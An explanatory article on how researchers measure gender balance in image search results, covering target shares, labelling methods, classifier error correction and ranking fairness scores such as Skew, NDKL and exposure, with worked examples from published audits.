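# Gender balance in top image search results: how it is measured and how balancing methods compare

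## What counts as a balanced page of image results?

Gender balance in image search is the split between women and men among the people pictured in the results for a query such as "CEO" or "nurse". Occupations make a convenient test because government statistics record who holds each job. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson used the first 100 images that Google returned for each of 45 occupations in July 2013. Women made up 11% of the people in the "CEO" images. According to the University of Washington's summary of the study, they made up 27% of chief executives in the United States.

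Most people would call 11% too low, but it is harder to say by how much. It was 16 percentage points below the share of women in the job and 39 points below half. It may also have matched the share of women in the web's photographs of chief executives, in which case the shortage came from the available photographs and not from Google's ranking.

"Women" and "men" here mean presented gender, the gender a viewer reads from the picture, which may differ from the person's own identity.

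### From a query to a page

*Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the image search setup common in research. A neural network turns every image in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. A second network does the same for the words of the query, and the two networks are trained to give an image and a fitting description similar embeddings. The system scores each image by its similarity to the query, usually using the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is highest when both point the same way. It returns the k highest-scoring images, called the top k results, in order of score. The candidate pool is all the images the system could have chosen from.

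Although no step in this procedure mentions gender, the networks learn from millions of captioned pictures from the web. If the pictures captioned with the word "engineer" mostly show men, pictures of men end up closer to that word. Kong and colleagues found that CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model from OpenAI, tended to give images of men higher scores for "engineer".

Commercial engines such as Google also match the query against keywords from the web pages around an image, as Celis and Keswani (2019) note in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*. According to *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, a Pew Research Center study by Lam, Broderick and colleagues (2018), the ranking may also be shaped by users' clicks and search histories and by the habits of the people who publish pictures. Google keeps its ranking method private, so outsiders can measure the results but can't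 tell which of these factors caused them.

The choice of k, the number of top results counted, affects the measurement. One picture changes the share of women by ten percentage points in a top 10 but by only one point in a top 100, and an odd number of pictures with one person each cannot be split evenly between women and men. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) plotted gender bias for every k from 1 to 10, and the values fluctuated below 5 and flattened from 5 onward.

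A re-ranking method takes images that a search system has already scored and selects or reorders them to meet a second goal, such as a more even gender split. It can therefore be added to a search engine whose scoring outsiders can't change. It can only use images already in the pool, so if the pool holds five images of women, the page can show at most five.

### Half, the workforce or the pool

Researchers judge a page against one of three target shares. The first is half women and half men. The second, the workforce share, is the percentage of women among people who do the job. The third, the pool share, is the percentage of women in the candidate pool.

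*Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2024) puts all of these into one formula. Each woman on the page counts as +1 and each man as −1, and the formula takes the average. Equal representation means an average near 0, and proportional representation means an average near that of a reference population. If women are 27% of chief executives, the reference average is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, while the 2013 page, with 11% women, had an average of −0.78. Equal representation is the case where the reference population is half women and half men, so the dispute is about which population to use.

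The same page can be close to one target and far from another. In the table, the 2013 figures come from the University of Washington and the 2018 figures from Lam and colleagues. The years show when the searches were run, and the workforce figures are from one year earlier in each case. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the results show fewer women than the target.

| Query | Women in top 100 | Women in the US job | Gap to workforce share | Gap to half |
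|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO (2013) | 11% | 27% | −16 | −39 |
| Author (2013) | 25% | 56% | −31 | −25 |
| Telemarketer (2013) | 64% | 50% | +14 | +14 |
| General manager (2018) | 15% | 34% | −19 | −35 |
| Truck driver (2018) | 15% | 6% | +9 | −35 |
| Plumber (2018) | 9% | 2% | +7 | −41 |

Image results for general managers and truck drivers both showed 15% women, so both were 35 points short of an even split. Compared with the actual share of women in each job, though, the general manager results showed fewer than half as many women, and the truck driver results showed two and a half times as many. The page for engineers nearly matches the profession but is far from an even split. The University of Washington reports 13% women on that page, which is within five points of the profession's share and 37 points from half.

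The table has no column for the pool share because nobody outside Google can count the pool. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 pictures of chief executives, 150 show women, and the engine returns 100 pictures, 15 of them of women. The page matches the pool exactly, but it is 35 percentage points short of half and 18 points short of the 2025 workforce share, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at 33.0%.

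Researchers have confused two sets of figures on women in image results for "CEO". In Kay and colleagues' searches of 2013, women made up 11% of the people shown, compared with 27% of actual CEOs. In Lam and colleagues' searches of summer 2018, the figures were 10% and 28%. In their abstract, Celis and Keswani credit "28% and 10%" to Kay and colleagues, and Oesterling and colleagues repeat the error and date the figures to 2015. The two sets are so close that the error does little harm to anyone's argument, but it makes two measurements taken five years apart look like one.

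### The case for each target

Kay and colleagues end their study by describing three ways a designer could set the gender split, without endorsing any of them. A stereotype model would keep or even widen the exaggeration already in the results. It counts as an option because leaving the search engine unchanged is also a design choice. Searchers might well like this model, since participants rated pages higher when the pictures fitted the stereotype, but it would give them a less accurate impression of the job. A reality model would match the page to the labour statistics, and a balanced model would move it toward equal numbers.

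Kong and colleagues argue that results for a query like "engineer" should show men and women in a 1:1 ratio, because the query doesn't specify a gender and the job is open to both. The objection is that equal numbers can misrepresent an occupation. Only 2% of plumbers were women in 2017, so a page of plumbers that is half women would not reflect the trade. Kay and colleagues also point out that someone who wants a typical plumber for a slide would have fewer images to choose from.

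How much the inaccuracy matters depends on whether people treat a page of results as a sample of the workforce. They seem to do so a little, and supporters of equal numbers rely on this. Kay and colleagues suggest that long exposure to balanced pages could weaken the stereotype, and that viewers' idea of a good page might then change too. The same effect on viewers is therefore a drawback for someone who wants the page to inform and a benefit for someone who wants it to change expectations, and measurement can't settle that disagreement.

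The workforce share is an appealing standard because anyone can look it up. Matching it would also require little change, since Kay and colleagues found that most pages were already close to the labour statistics, and correcting them would have little effect on how good the results seem. The moral objection is that a page matched to an unequal profession helps to perpetuate the inequality. If stereotypes help to steer people into jobs, as Kay and colleagues argue, then the pictures have partly shaped the statistic that would be used to justify them.

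There is a more mundane problem, which I think gets too little attention in this literature — who counts as holding the job?

The benchmark for a balanced page depends on which workers are counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1.8 million chief executives, a third of them women, while *Women run a record 11% of Fortune 500 companies in 2026* (Lake, 2026) counts 55 women leading the 500 largest American companies by revenue. A page with 11% women would therefore match the Fortune 500 but show only a third of the share of women among all chief executives. The problem is worse for "cleaner," which combines two very different groups. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of AI image generators, uses a workforce share of 46% women, a weighted average of janitors (about 29%) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). A page with 46% women would resemble neither group. Outside the United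 States, a benchmark may not exist. Lam and colleagues ran searches for 18 countries but could not say whether women were over- or underrepresented because they lacked comparable job data.

Using the pool share as the target requires no outside statistics. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) traces the idea to Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi, who argued in 2002 that a fair search neither exaggerates nor marginalizes any set of items in the database. If the page matches the pool, the ranking has added no skew. *FairCLIP* (2022) and *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) both use this target, comparing each group's share of the results with its share of the whole image set.

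The weakness of the pool share is that the pool contains whatever people chose to photograph and upload. Kay and colleagues note that a search engine that faithfully indexes biased material will return the same bias, even without prejudice in the algorithm or its designers. Kong and colleagues showed this by running an existing method, which strips gender information out of the embeddings, on 45 occupations. The link between gender and similarity score nearly vanished, as the pool-share standard requires. But the top 100 results stayed lopsided, with most occupations near a 70–30 split, because the pool itself was lopsided. The pool share is therefore a good measure for diagnosing a ranking algorithm but a poor one for judging what the viewer sees.

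Whether a page counts as balanced also depends on which pool of images it is compared with. Suppose women make up half of the people in a collection but appear in only 15% of its pictures of chief executives. A page of "CEO" results with 15% women matches the pictures of chief executives but is 35 percentage points below the share in the whole collection.

Researchers have not agreed on a target for image search, or in neighbouring fields such as AI image generation. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares AI-generated pictures of workers with an even split between men and women, and reports 61.0% men across 965 images as a bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares such pictures with the US workforce. A generator that drew women as 18.5% of programmers, their actual share in 2025, would fail the first test and pass the second.

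Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, explicitly treat the target as a design decision that domain experts and a broad range of users should make. They define diversity as closeness to a chosen distribution over social groups, and distinguish it from heterogeneity, which is variety of any kind. For example, a page showing a hundred male chief executives in different offices, poses and lighting is heterogeneous but has no gender diversity.

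A page can also meet its target and still demean the people on it. Kay and colleagues found that many pictures of female construction workers were sexualized caricatures. Mitchell and colleagues show a set of images for the same query in which the men are working on modern sites, while the women appear in nostalgic images, as toys or as clip art. All three targets use only the number of people of each gender, so they don't measure this difference in portrayal.

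### The anti-stereotypical share

Averaging the share of women over many queries can hide the skew that researchers are looking for. If a "plumber" page shows only men and a "nurse" page shows only women, the average share of women is 50%, and the engine looks perfectly balanced.

Celis and Keswani therefore prefer the anti-stereotypical share, which is the share of whichever gender is the minority in the occupation, such as women for plumbers or men for nurses. Both of those pages score zero. The choice of measure made a large difference to their results. They collected Google's top 100 images for 96 occupations in December 2019 and compared them with Kay and colleagues' older set. The share of women had risen from 37% to 45%, five points short of half. The anti-stereotypical share had risen only to 30%, from 21% or 22% (the paper gives both). Women had become more visible overall, but most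 pages still showed mainly the expected gender.

The measure has two limitations. It uses labour statistics to decide which gender is the minority, so in an evenly split job a tiny difference in those statistics can change the score substantially. Telemarketers were 50% women in the statistics behind the 2013 comparison, and the page showed 64% women. The page scores 36% if men are the minority by a fraction of a point, and 64% if women are. A low score also does not mean that a page understates the minority. The 2018 "plumber" page scores only 9%, but its share of women was more than four times the share in the trade.

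## How are the people in the results counted?

The 9% share of women on the 2018 "plumber" page depends on which faces Lam and colleagues counted and on how often their software mistook men for women. Kay and colleagues instead paid online workers to label whole images, as did Celis and Keswani. In *Perceptions in Pixels* (2024), Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues had workers label individual people in Google and Bing results for real searches by a panel of US residents.

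| Audit | Who assigns gender | What they count | Options besides woman and man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Three workers per image, majority label | Images showing people of one gender | Children, unknown gender |
| Lam and colleagues | A face classifier | Every face the software detects | None |
| Celis and Keswani | Three workers per image, majority label | The primary person in each image | Not applicable, cannot determine |
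| Gleason and colleagues | At least two workers per person | Up to three people per image | Non-binary presenting, unsure |

### Which pages and which people

Kay and colleagues started with 96 occupations and discarded more than half of them. Workers recorded whether each image showed nobody, one person or several, and whether the people were women, men, children or of unknown gender. The researchers discarded any image without a majority label, and then any occupation in which fewer than 80% of the images had one. Only 64% of the "firefighter" images had a majority label, largely because most of them showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some workers marked as male although the gender was unclear. They also discarded "dishwasher" because the search mostly returned machines.

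The researchers dropped "hairdresser" because too many of its pictures showed a hairdresser and a client together, and the labels did not identify which was which. They considered asking workers whether each person held the job, but the answers would depend on who the workers thought could be a hairdresser. The labels would then contain the stereotype the study was meant to measure.

Lam and colleagues reviewed the results for 239 job titles themselves and kept a title only if more than half of its images showed only people doing the job. Of these titles, 44% passed. Another 23% failed because most of their images mixed workers with other people, such as preschool teachers with their pupils. A further 31% failed because most images showed no face or an irrelevant one, such as the customers who fill the results for "barber" in many languages. Because the review judged whole pages, the software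 still counted every face it found on a page that passed, so a customer standing beside a plumber counted as a plumber.

Both filters tend to remove jobs that people do alongside clients, patients or children. To check whether this had distorted their sample, Kay and colleagues compared the workforce gender mix of their 45 remaining occupations with that of all 535 in the government statistics. They found no significant difference (p = 0.765). The check did not cover the images, so image results for client-facing jobs could still be skewed differently. Celis and Keswani kept all 96 occupations, including hairdressers and firefighters.

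Group photographs cause a different problem. Suppose a page has ten images: eight portraits of men, one portrait of a woman, and one photograph of two women with a man. Kay and colleagues' method leaves out the mixed photograph and finds women in one image out of nine, or 11%. Lam and colleagues' method finds 3 women among 12 faces, or 25%. Gleason and colleagues give the people in an image equal weight within it, so if every image counts the same, the page scores 17%. (In practice they also give more weight to images in positions that attract more clicks.)

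The auditors also treat drawings and hidden faces differently. Lam and colleagues used Google's "photo" filter to exclude clip art and animation. Gleason and colleagues labelled only people with visible faces. Celis and Keswani kept cartoons and obscured people in the set and let the workers labelling the images decline to assign a gender.

### How far labellers agree

Two people labelling a page of mostly men will agree often even if they are careless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the proportion of images on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

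κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two workers each label 90% of the images as men and 10% as women. They would agree on 82% of the images by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. On an evenly split page, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 91% gives a kappa of 0.82.

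Celis and Keswani had about 620 participants, who each labelled around 50 images. They calculated kappa for every pair of participants with more than five images in common and got a mean of 0.58 and a median of 0.62, which they describe as moderate agreement. Some pairs shared only six images, so the individual values are very noisy. Gleason and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers, and report a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.85 for gender. Their workers saw only people with visible faces, which probably explains much of the difference.

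High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. A majority vote removes many careless errors. If three workers each mislabel 12% of images independently, the majority is wrong on only 4%. But people who look at the same silhouette don't err independently. If all three assume that a firefighter is a man, they agree perfectly, and kappa can't reveal the mistake.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

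Of every 100 images in Celis and Keswani's set, 35 received a male label, 26 a female label and 39 neither. Images labeled female are therefore 26% of the whole set but 43% of the images with a gender label (26 / (35 + 26)).

The second figure is the more sensible measure, since a picture of an empty office shouldn't lower either gender's share. But it assumes that the proportion of women is the same among people whose gender nobody could determine as among those who were labelled. If 10 of the 39 unlabelled images showed real people, the true share of women could range from 26 out of 71 (37%) to 36 out of 71 (51%).

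The paper gives 45%, and rounding doesn't explain the difference from 43%. Celis and Keswani probably averaged the shares for the 96 occupations, as they do when comparing selection methods, though they don't say so for this figure. That average can differ from the pooled share when some pages have more labelled images than others. For example, one page might have 80 labelled images, including 20 of women, and another might have 40, including 30 of women. Pooling the images gives 50 out of 120, or 42%, while averaging the two pages' shares, 25% and 75%, gives 50%. The 45% would make sense if pages with a higher share of women tended to have fewer labelled images.

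The denominator matters even more for skin tone. Celis and Keswani give the share of dark-skinned people in Google's results as 10% in one place and 16% in another. The 10% is a share of all images in the top 100, while the 16% is for the top 50 and appears to leave out unlabelled images. Leaving out images without a skin-tone label would also raise the top 100 figure to 16% (10 of 62).

### What a classifier's errors do to the share

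Lam and colleagues assembled 26,981 labelled faces, trained their classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, where it was 95% accurate. It did worse on real search results. Three workers labelled each of 996 faces from the results, and the classifier was right on 88% of the 924 faces where all three agreed. Many of its mistakes were on blurry, small or partly obscured faces. Its true accuracy on search results may be lower than 88%, because that figure leaves out the 72 faces on which the workers disagreed. Celis and Keswani saw a bigger drop with a ready-made gender classifier, which was 95% accurate on celebrity photographs but wrong on 30% of their occupation images.

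On a lopsided page these errors don't cancel out, because there are far more people of one gender to misread. Let w be the true share of women, a the proportion of men whom the classifier labels as women, and b the proportion of women whom it labels as men. On average,

measured share = w(1 − b) + (1 − w)a

If a and b are both 12%, the measured share is 0.12 + 0.76w. A page with no women scores 12%, a page with only women scores 88%, and an evenly split page still scores 50%.

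Lam and colleagues report 10% women for chief executives and 9% for plumbers, both below that 12% floor. The error rate may well have been lower on those pages, but a uniform 12% error could also produce these figures if the pages showed almost no women. The floor applies only to an average, and chance typically moves the result on a page of 100 faces by about three points.

The validation figures do show that the classifier made more mistakes on women than on men. Of the faces it labelled male, 93% were men, and it recognised 90% of the men. Combined with 88% overall accuracy, this means that a typical 100 faces in the check included about 72 men, 7 of whom the classifier labelled as women, and 28 women, 5 of whom it labelled as men. The error rates are then roughly 10% for men and 17% for women, and the formula becomes 0.10 + 0.73w. Solving it for w gives the share of women that would produce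 each published figure:

| Query | Published share of women | Share after correction | Women in the US job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Chief executive | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Machinist | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| Truck driver | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| General manager | 15% | 7% | 34% |
| All 105 jobs | 40% | 41% | 46% |

The correction hardly changes the average over all jobs, but it changes the extreme pages a great deal. Before the correction, the share of women on the truck driver page seemed to be two and a half times their share in the job. After it, the two shares roughly match. For general managers, the gap grows from 19 points to 27.

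These corrected figures are rough. The formula gives slightly less than zero for plumbers, which is impossible. The error rates must also vary from page to page, since a sharp office portrait is easier to classify than a small figure in a hard hat. A proper correction would need a hand-labelled sample from each page. Lam and colleagues don't describe any correction in their methodology.

The errors also weaken one of their findings. They counted a job or a page as dominated by one gender if that gender made up at least 80% of it, and 38% of the jobs but only 21% of the pages met that threshold. With the error rates above, a page would have to be about 96% women for the classifier to label 80% of the people as women, so some of the apparent mixing may come from misclassified faces.

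### Labelling with vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text, can now do this labelling for more images than any crowd could manage. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) used one in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* on 11.3 million Google Images results for about 40,000 English words. They gave the model the same instruction for every image and left out the search term, so it couldn't infer a gender from the word "nurse", though a uniform in the image could still influence its label. The model classified each of the 1.2 million faces as male or female, and labelled 67.3% of them male.

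In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled about 200 million people in a large collection of captioned web images as female, male, mixed or unclear. Three vision-language models first labelled a sample. The researchers then selected 100,000 images, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier. It scored 97.2% on images held back from the same set, which is an easy test because the models had already agreed on nearly all of them. On two outside datasets it scored 95% and 90%.

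The more informative check used 648 images that two people also labelled. The classifier never confused a man with a woman. It disagreed with the human labellers when it gave a gender to images they had marked "unclear" or "mixed", sometimes judging by the clothes of a person who was mostly out of sight. On clear pictures it did much better than the 2018 classifier, although the test images came from the web in general and not from occupation searches. The firefighter problem recurs with silhouettes.

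Some evidence suggests the guesses may lean toward men. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that ambiguous pictures weaken the models' internal representation of women. The paper counts nurses and doctors in scrubs as ambiguous from typical angles. If the models' answers follow the same pattern, an automated audit would count too many men on the pages where workers wear uniforms or protective clothing.

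### Skin tone is harder to label

Celis and Keswani used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. At least two of the three workers chose the same type for only about 40% of the images. Merging types 1 to 3 into "fair" and types 4 to 6 into "dark" raised the figure to 62%, because workers who disagreed about the exact type often agreed about the broader group.

Gleason and colleagues chose the Monk scale, which has ten levels and represents darker skin better. Agreement was still only 0.44 to 0.52, even with a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The workers' own skin tone also correlated with the skin tone labels they chose (r = 0.21), while their gender had almost no association with their gender labels. In an example image from Gustafson and colleagues' *FACET* (2023), a dataset for testing computer vision systems, raters disagreed about one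 guitarist's skin tone, with ratings from 3 to 6.

Skin tone also lacks an obvious target share, because US labour statistics record race, not skin tone. Celis and Keswani compared the share of dark-skinned people in the images with the share of Black workers in the job. Gleason and colleagues used the midpoint of the Monk scale, 5.5, which doesn't describe any actual population. Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, measured race instead, which allows a direct comparison with the workforce. But people disagree about race in photographs too. Agreement between Girrbach and colleagues' two human labellers on race and ethnicity had a kappa of only 0.654.

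### What a gender label can claim

Girrbach and colleagues describe several objections to their own gender labels. Any label rests on social norms about how women and men look, so it will misgender some people, and a choice of only two labels leaves out non-binary people. Labelling millions of images can also make one society's way of judging gender from faces look like objective fact. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that commercial labelling services tagged some pictures of a single person as both "Man" and "Woman", and questioned whether such labels are appropriate.

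The auditors reply that they are measuring what a viewer sees. Celis and Keswani argue that a page of chief executives who all look like men is not diverse enough to counter the stereotype, however those people identify. This is a good defence of claims about a page, which don't depend on anyone's identity. But an auditor who measures what viewers see also has to record when viewers can't tell a person's gender, and a classifier with only two outputs can't do that.

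Kay and colleagues used two gender categories because the labour statistics have only two. Gleason and colleagues added a "non-binary presenting" category. Leaving this category out is a choice not to recognise non-binary people in the audit, although including it would probably change the share of women very little, because less than 1% of the gender labels in the *FACET* dataset are non-binary, according to Girrbach and colleagues.

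Who the viewers are also matters. The crowd workers in the audits by Kay, by Celis and Keswani, and by Gleason were all in the United States. Lam and colleagues applied one classifier to results from 18 countries, where people may interpret the same hair and clothing differently.

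## Which scores describe the balance of the top results?

Researchers turn the gender labels on a page of results into a balance score, and two scores can rank the same two pages in opposite order. To see how the scores differ, we can compute them all on one list of ten images, each showing one clearly labelled person. Women are at positions 4, 7 and 9, men are at the other seven, and the target is half women.

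The share of women is 3 out of 10, or 0.30. The gap is the share minus the target, 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, and the minus sign means too few women. With ten images, replacing two men with women would meet the target.

### Skew

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, use a ratio instead of a difference. They built their scores for LinkedIn, where recruiters search for job candidates, but the scores work for images too. For each group,

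Skew@k = ln(share of the group in the top k / target share of the group)

In the ten-image list, Skew is ln(0.30 / 0.50) = −0.51 for women and ln(0.70 / 0.50) = 0.34 for men. Zero means that the group is on target. The logarithm puts twice the target and half the target equally far from zero, at 0.69 and −0.69. (The paper's own worked example gives ln(0.5) as about −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

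MaxSkew is the largest Skew of any group, here 0.34, and MinSkew is the smallest, here −0.51. Undoing the logarithm gives a group's share of the results as a fraction of its target share. LinkedIn's average MinSkew@100 was −0.259 before re-ranking and −0.011 after, so the under-represented gender rose from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%.

Skew can't be calculated when a group is absent, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Geyik and colleagues mention that the calculation may need an adjustment but don't prescribe one. Suppose all ten images show men. If a researcher adds one imaginary image of each gender before computing the shares, Skew for women is −1.79. If the researcher adds a tenth of an image of each, it is −3.93. The score for a completely one-sided page therefore depends on an arbitrary constant. MaxSkew avoids this problem because it uses only the over-represented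 group, but with a target of half it can't exceed 0.69.

Ratios and differences can also rank pages differently. In the published 2018 figures, the gap is 7 percentage points for plumbers (9% women on the page, 2% in the trade) and 19 for general managers (15% and 34%), so the general manager page looks almost three times as far off. But MaxSkew is 1.50 for plumbers and 0.25 for general managers, so by that score the plumber page looks six times as far off. The gap measures the share of pictures that are out of line, while Skew measures the error relative to the target, which makes Skew very sensitive when the target is small.

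A small k makes this worse. With ten images and a 2% target, no top 10 can score well, because Skew for women is undefined if the page has no women and at least 1.61 if it has any.

### Where the women appear

None of these scores depends on the order of the images, although people look at the first results more than the last. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a place in the ranking as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Search companies can measure it with eye-tracking or estimate it by swapping items and recording what changes.

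Researchers without such data often use a formula. A common one, which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes, gives each position a weight of 1 / log2(position + 1). The first image has a weight of 1, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29. A group's exposure is the total weight of its positions. In the ten-image list, the women's weights add up to 1.07 out of 4.54, so they get 23% of the exposure. If the same three women move to positions 1, 2 and 3, they get 47%, although they are still 30% of the images.

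The second list splits total attention almost equally between pictures of women and pictures of men. But the average picture of a woman now gets about twice as much attention as the average picture of a man, whereas in the original list it got 71% as much. The total shows how much a viewer sees of each gender, and the average shows whether the ordering favours one of them. An auditor who reports "equal exposure" needs to specify whether the total or the average is equal.

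The weights are also a guess. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), which describes a shared test of document search systems, models a reader who starts at the top, moves on to each next result with a certain probability, and may stop early after finding something useful. If the reader moves on half the time, whether or not a result was useful, each weight is half the one before. Women then get 7% of the attention in the original list and 88% when they come first. Both formulas assume that people read a list from top to bottom, but image results usually appear in a grid, where several pictures are visible at once. Weights based on clicks, like those of Gleason and colleagues, probably suit image results better.

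NDKL, short for normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence, combines order with a target. Geyik and colleagues compute the gender mix of the first image, then of the first two, the first three and so on, and measure how far each mix is from the target:

d(i) = w · ln(w / 0.5) + m · ln(m / 0.5)

Here w and m are the shares of women and men among the first i images, and the target for each is 0.5. A share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The Kullback–Leibler divergence d(i) is 0 when the mix matches the target and 0.69 when only one gender is present. NDKL is the weighted average of d(i) over all positions, with the same logarithmic weights as before.

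The ten-image list has an NDKL of 0.40. The first three images, all of men, account for about four fifths of that. Moving the women to the top lowers NDKL only to 0.35, because three women in a row are as far from an even mix as three men. As Geyik and colleagues acknowledge, the score doesn't show which group is underrepresented, and it is harder to interpret than Skew.

NDKL can't reach zero with a target of half, because the first image shows only one gender. Even a list that alternates five women and five men scores 0.16. Geyik and colleagues also define a score that allows for this. At each position, they multiply the target by the number of images so far and round down, then count the positions where any group has fewer images than that. The original list fails at nine of its ten positions, and the alternating list fails at none.

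An even simpler score is the position of the first woman, which is 4 in the original list. If three women and seven men were in random order, the first woman would be at position 2.75 on average, and at position 4 or later 29% of the time. A single list therefore gives little evidence that the ranking pushed women down, but the same pattern over many queries would give more. This score also ignores every image after the first woman.

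| Score (target: half) | Women at 4, 7, 9 | Women at 1, 2, 3 | Five women, alternating, woman first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gap | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Skew for women | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| MaxSkew | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Women's share of attention | 23% | 47% | 55% |
| NDKL | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Positions with too few of a group | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Position of the first woman | 4 | 1 | 1 |

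In the alternating list, women get 55% of the attention because a woman comes first. On a single page, alternating always favors whichever gender comes first, but a search engine can balance the attention over time by putting a man first in half of the searches. The TREC evaluation measures each group's exposure this way, as an average over the several rankings each system returns for the same query.

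### Averages over many queries

A study of a search system covers many queries, so it also needs a way to combine their scores. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* uses Bias@K. For one query,

bias = (images of men − images of women) / (images of men + images of women)

and Bias@K is the average over all queries. The ten-image list scores (7 − 3) / 10 = +0.40, where a plus sign means more men. The queries in the study were photo captions that the researchers had made neutral, for example by changing "a man with a red helmet" to "a person with a red helmet". One search model had a Bias@10 of 0.396 on the Flickr30K photo collection, which corresponds to about 70% men among the images with a gender label.

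That conversion works only if most queries return at least one image with a gender label. An image with no people, or with both men and women, has no label. If a query's top K images are all unlabeled, it scores 0, the same as a perfect balance. This matters most at K = 1, where a single unlabeled image produces a zero. The same model scored only 0.11 at K = 1, and I suspect these zeros explain much of the difference.

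A bigger problem is that positive and negative values cancel in an average. A page where 90% of the people are women has a bias of −0.80, and one where 10% are women has a bias of +0.80. Their average is 0, the same as for two evenly split pages. The signed average shows whether the system favours men or women overall, but not whether individual pages are balanced.

Taking the absolute value of each query's gap before averaging solves this. Both pages are 0.40 from an even split, so the average is 0.40. Squaring the gaps also works and gives more weight to pages with large gaps. Two pages with gaps of 0.20 each have the same average absolute gap as two pages with gaps of 0 and 0.40, but the average squared gap is 0.04 for the first pair and 0.08 for the second.

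In these versions, chance differences no longer cancel, so even a fair system scores above zero. If a coin flip decided the gender in every image, the average absolute gap would be about 12 percentage points for a top 10 and 4 points for a top 100. A study that reports an average absolute gap of 12 points at k = 10 has found no more imbalance than coin flips would produce. The signed and absolute averages are most useful together, because the signed average shows the direction of the imbalance and the absolute average shows its size.

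### Presence and inclusion

Mitchell and colleagues replace the single target with a range. Their presence score compares a group's share with the range's lower and upper bounds. In its simplest form, the score is 1 if the share reaches the lower bound and 0 if it doesn't. One lower bound they mention comes from the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to look for hiring discrimination. Four fifths of an equal share is 40%, so in the ten-image list women score 0 and men score 1.

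The diversity score then combines the presence scores of all the groups by taking their minimum, average or maximum. For the same list, these give 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The maximum is useless for judging gender balance, since a page of only men would also score 1. The minimum is the strictest, because one missing group brings the score to zero.

The result also depends on whether researchers score each image separately or the whole page. A portrait of one person has no gender diversity, and Mitchell and colleagues give each single-person image in their worked example a diversity of 0. Averaging these image scores would give 0 even for a page with five portraits of women and five of men. To measure gender balance, the presence score has to use the share of each gender across the whole page.

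The inclusion score measures how well the results represent a particular person. It ranges from −1, for an image the person finds stereotypical, to 1, for a close match. If a match in gender counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the ten-image list has an average inclusion of 0.30 for a woman and 0.70 for a man. A page of only women would score 1 for a woman but have no gender diversity.

The same inclusion scores can lead to different results depending on how they are combined. In the worked example, a 70-year-old woman with the darkest of six skin types searches for "scientist", and the system has to choose two of three images, all of women who differ in age and skin tone. It chooses the first and third images if it picks the pair with the highest average inclusion, but the first and second if it picks the pair whose worst score is highest.

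Mitchell and colleagues tested whether these scores match people's impressions. Online raters compared sets of stock photographs for eight occupations, and 491 responses passed the quality checks. The sets designed to be both diverse and inclusive got the highest ratings for both qualities, and those designed to be neither got the lowest. But the raters didn't cleanly separate the two qualities, since they rated the sets designed to be diverse but not inclusive as more inclusive than diverse. The test supports the scores as a rough guide, but it is weak evidence that ordinary viewers distinguish diversity from inclusion.

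### Gender combined with other groups

A page can be balanced by gender and by race and still leave out a combination of the two. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a Black woman whose film recommendations are half films starring Black men and half films starring white women. Half of the stars are women and half are Black, yet none is a Black woman.

Real retrieval results show a similar pattern. Oesterling and colleagues ran ten occupation queries on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by gender, age and race, and averaged the makeup of the top 50 results. Indian people made up 24% of the results, more than an equal share (20%) for each of the five racial groups in the data. But Indian women made up only 2.8%, compared with 21.2% for Indian men. This gap would not be visible from the overall share of women (32.2%) or the share of Indian people.

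Their score, multi-group proportional representation (MPR), extends the average of +1s and −1s described earlier to many groups at once. A researcher chooses several such statistics, and MPR is the largest difference, in either direction, between a statistic's average on the page and its average in a reference population. With gender alone and an evenly split reference population, the ten-image list has an MPR of 0.40, the same size as its Bias@10.

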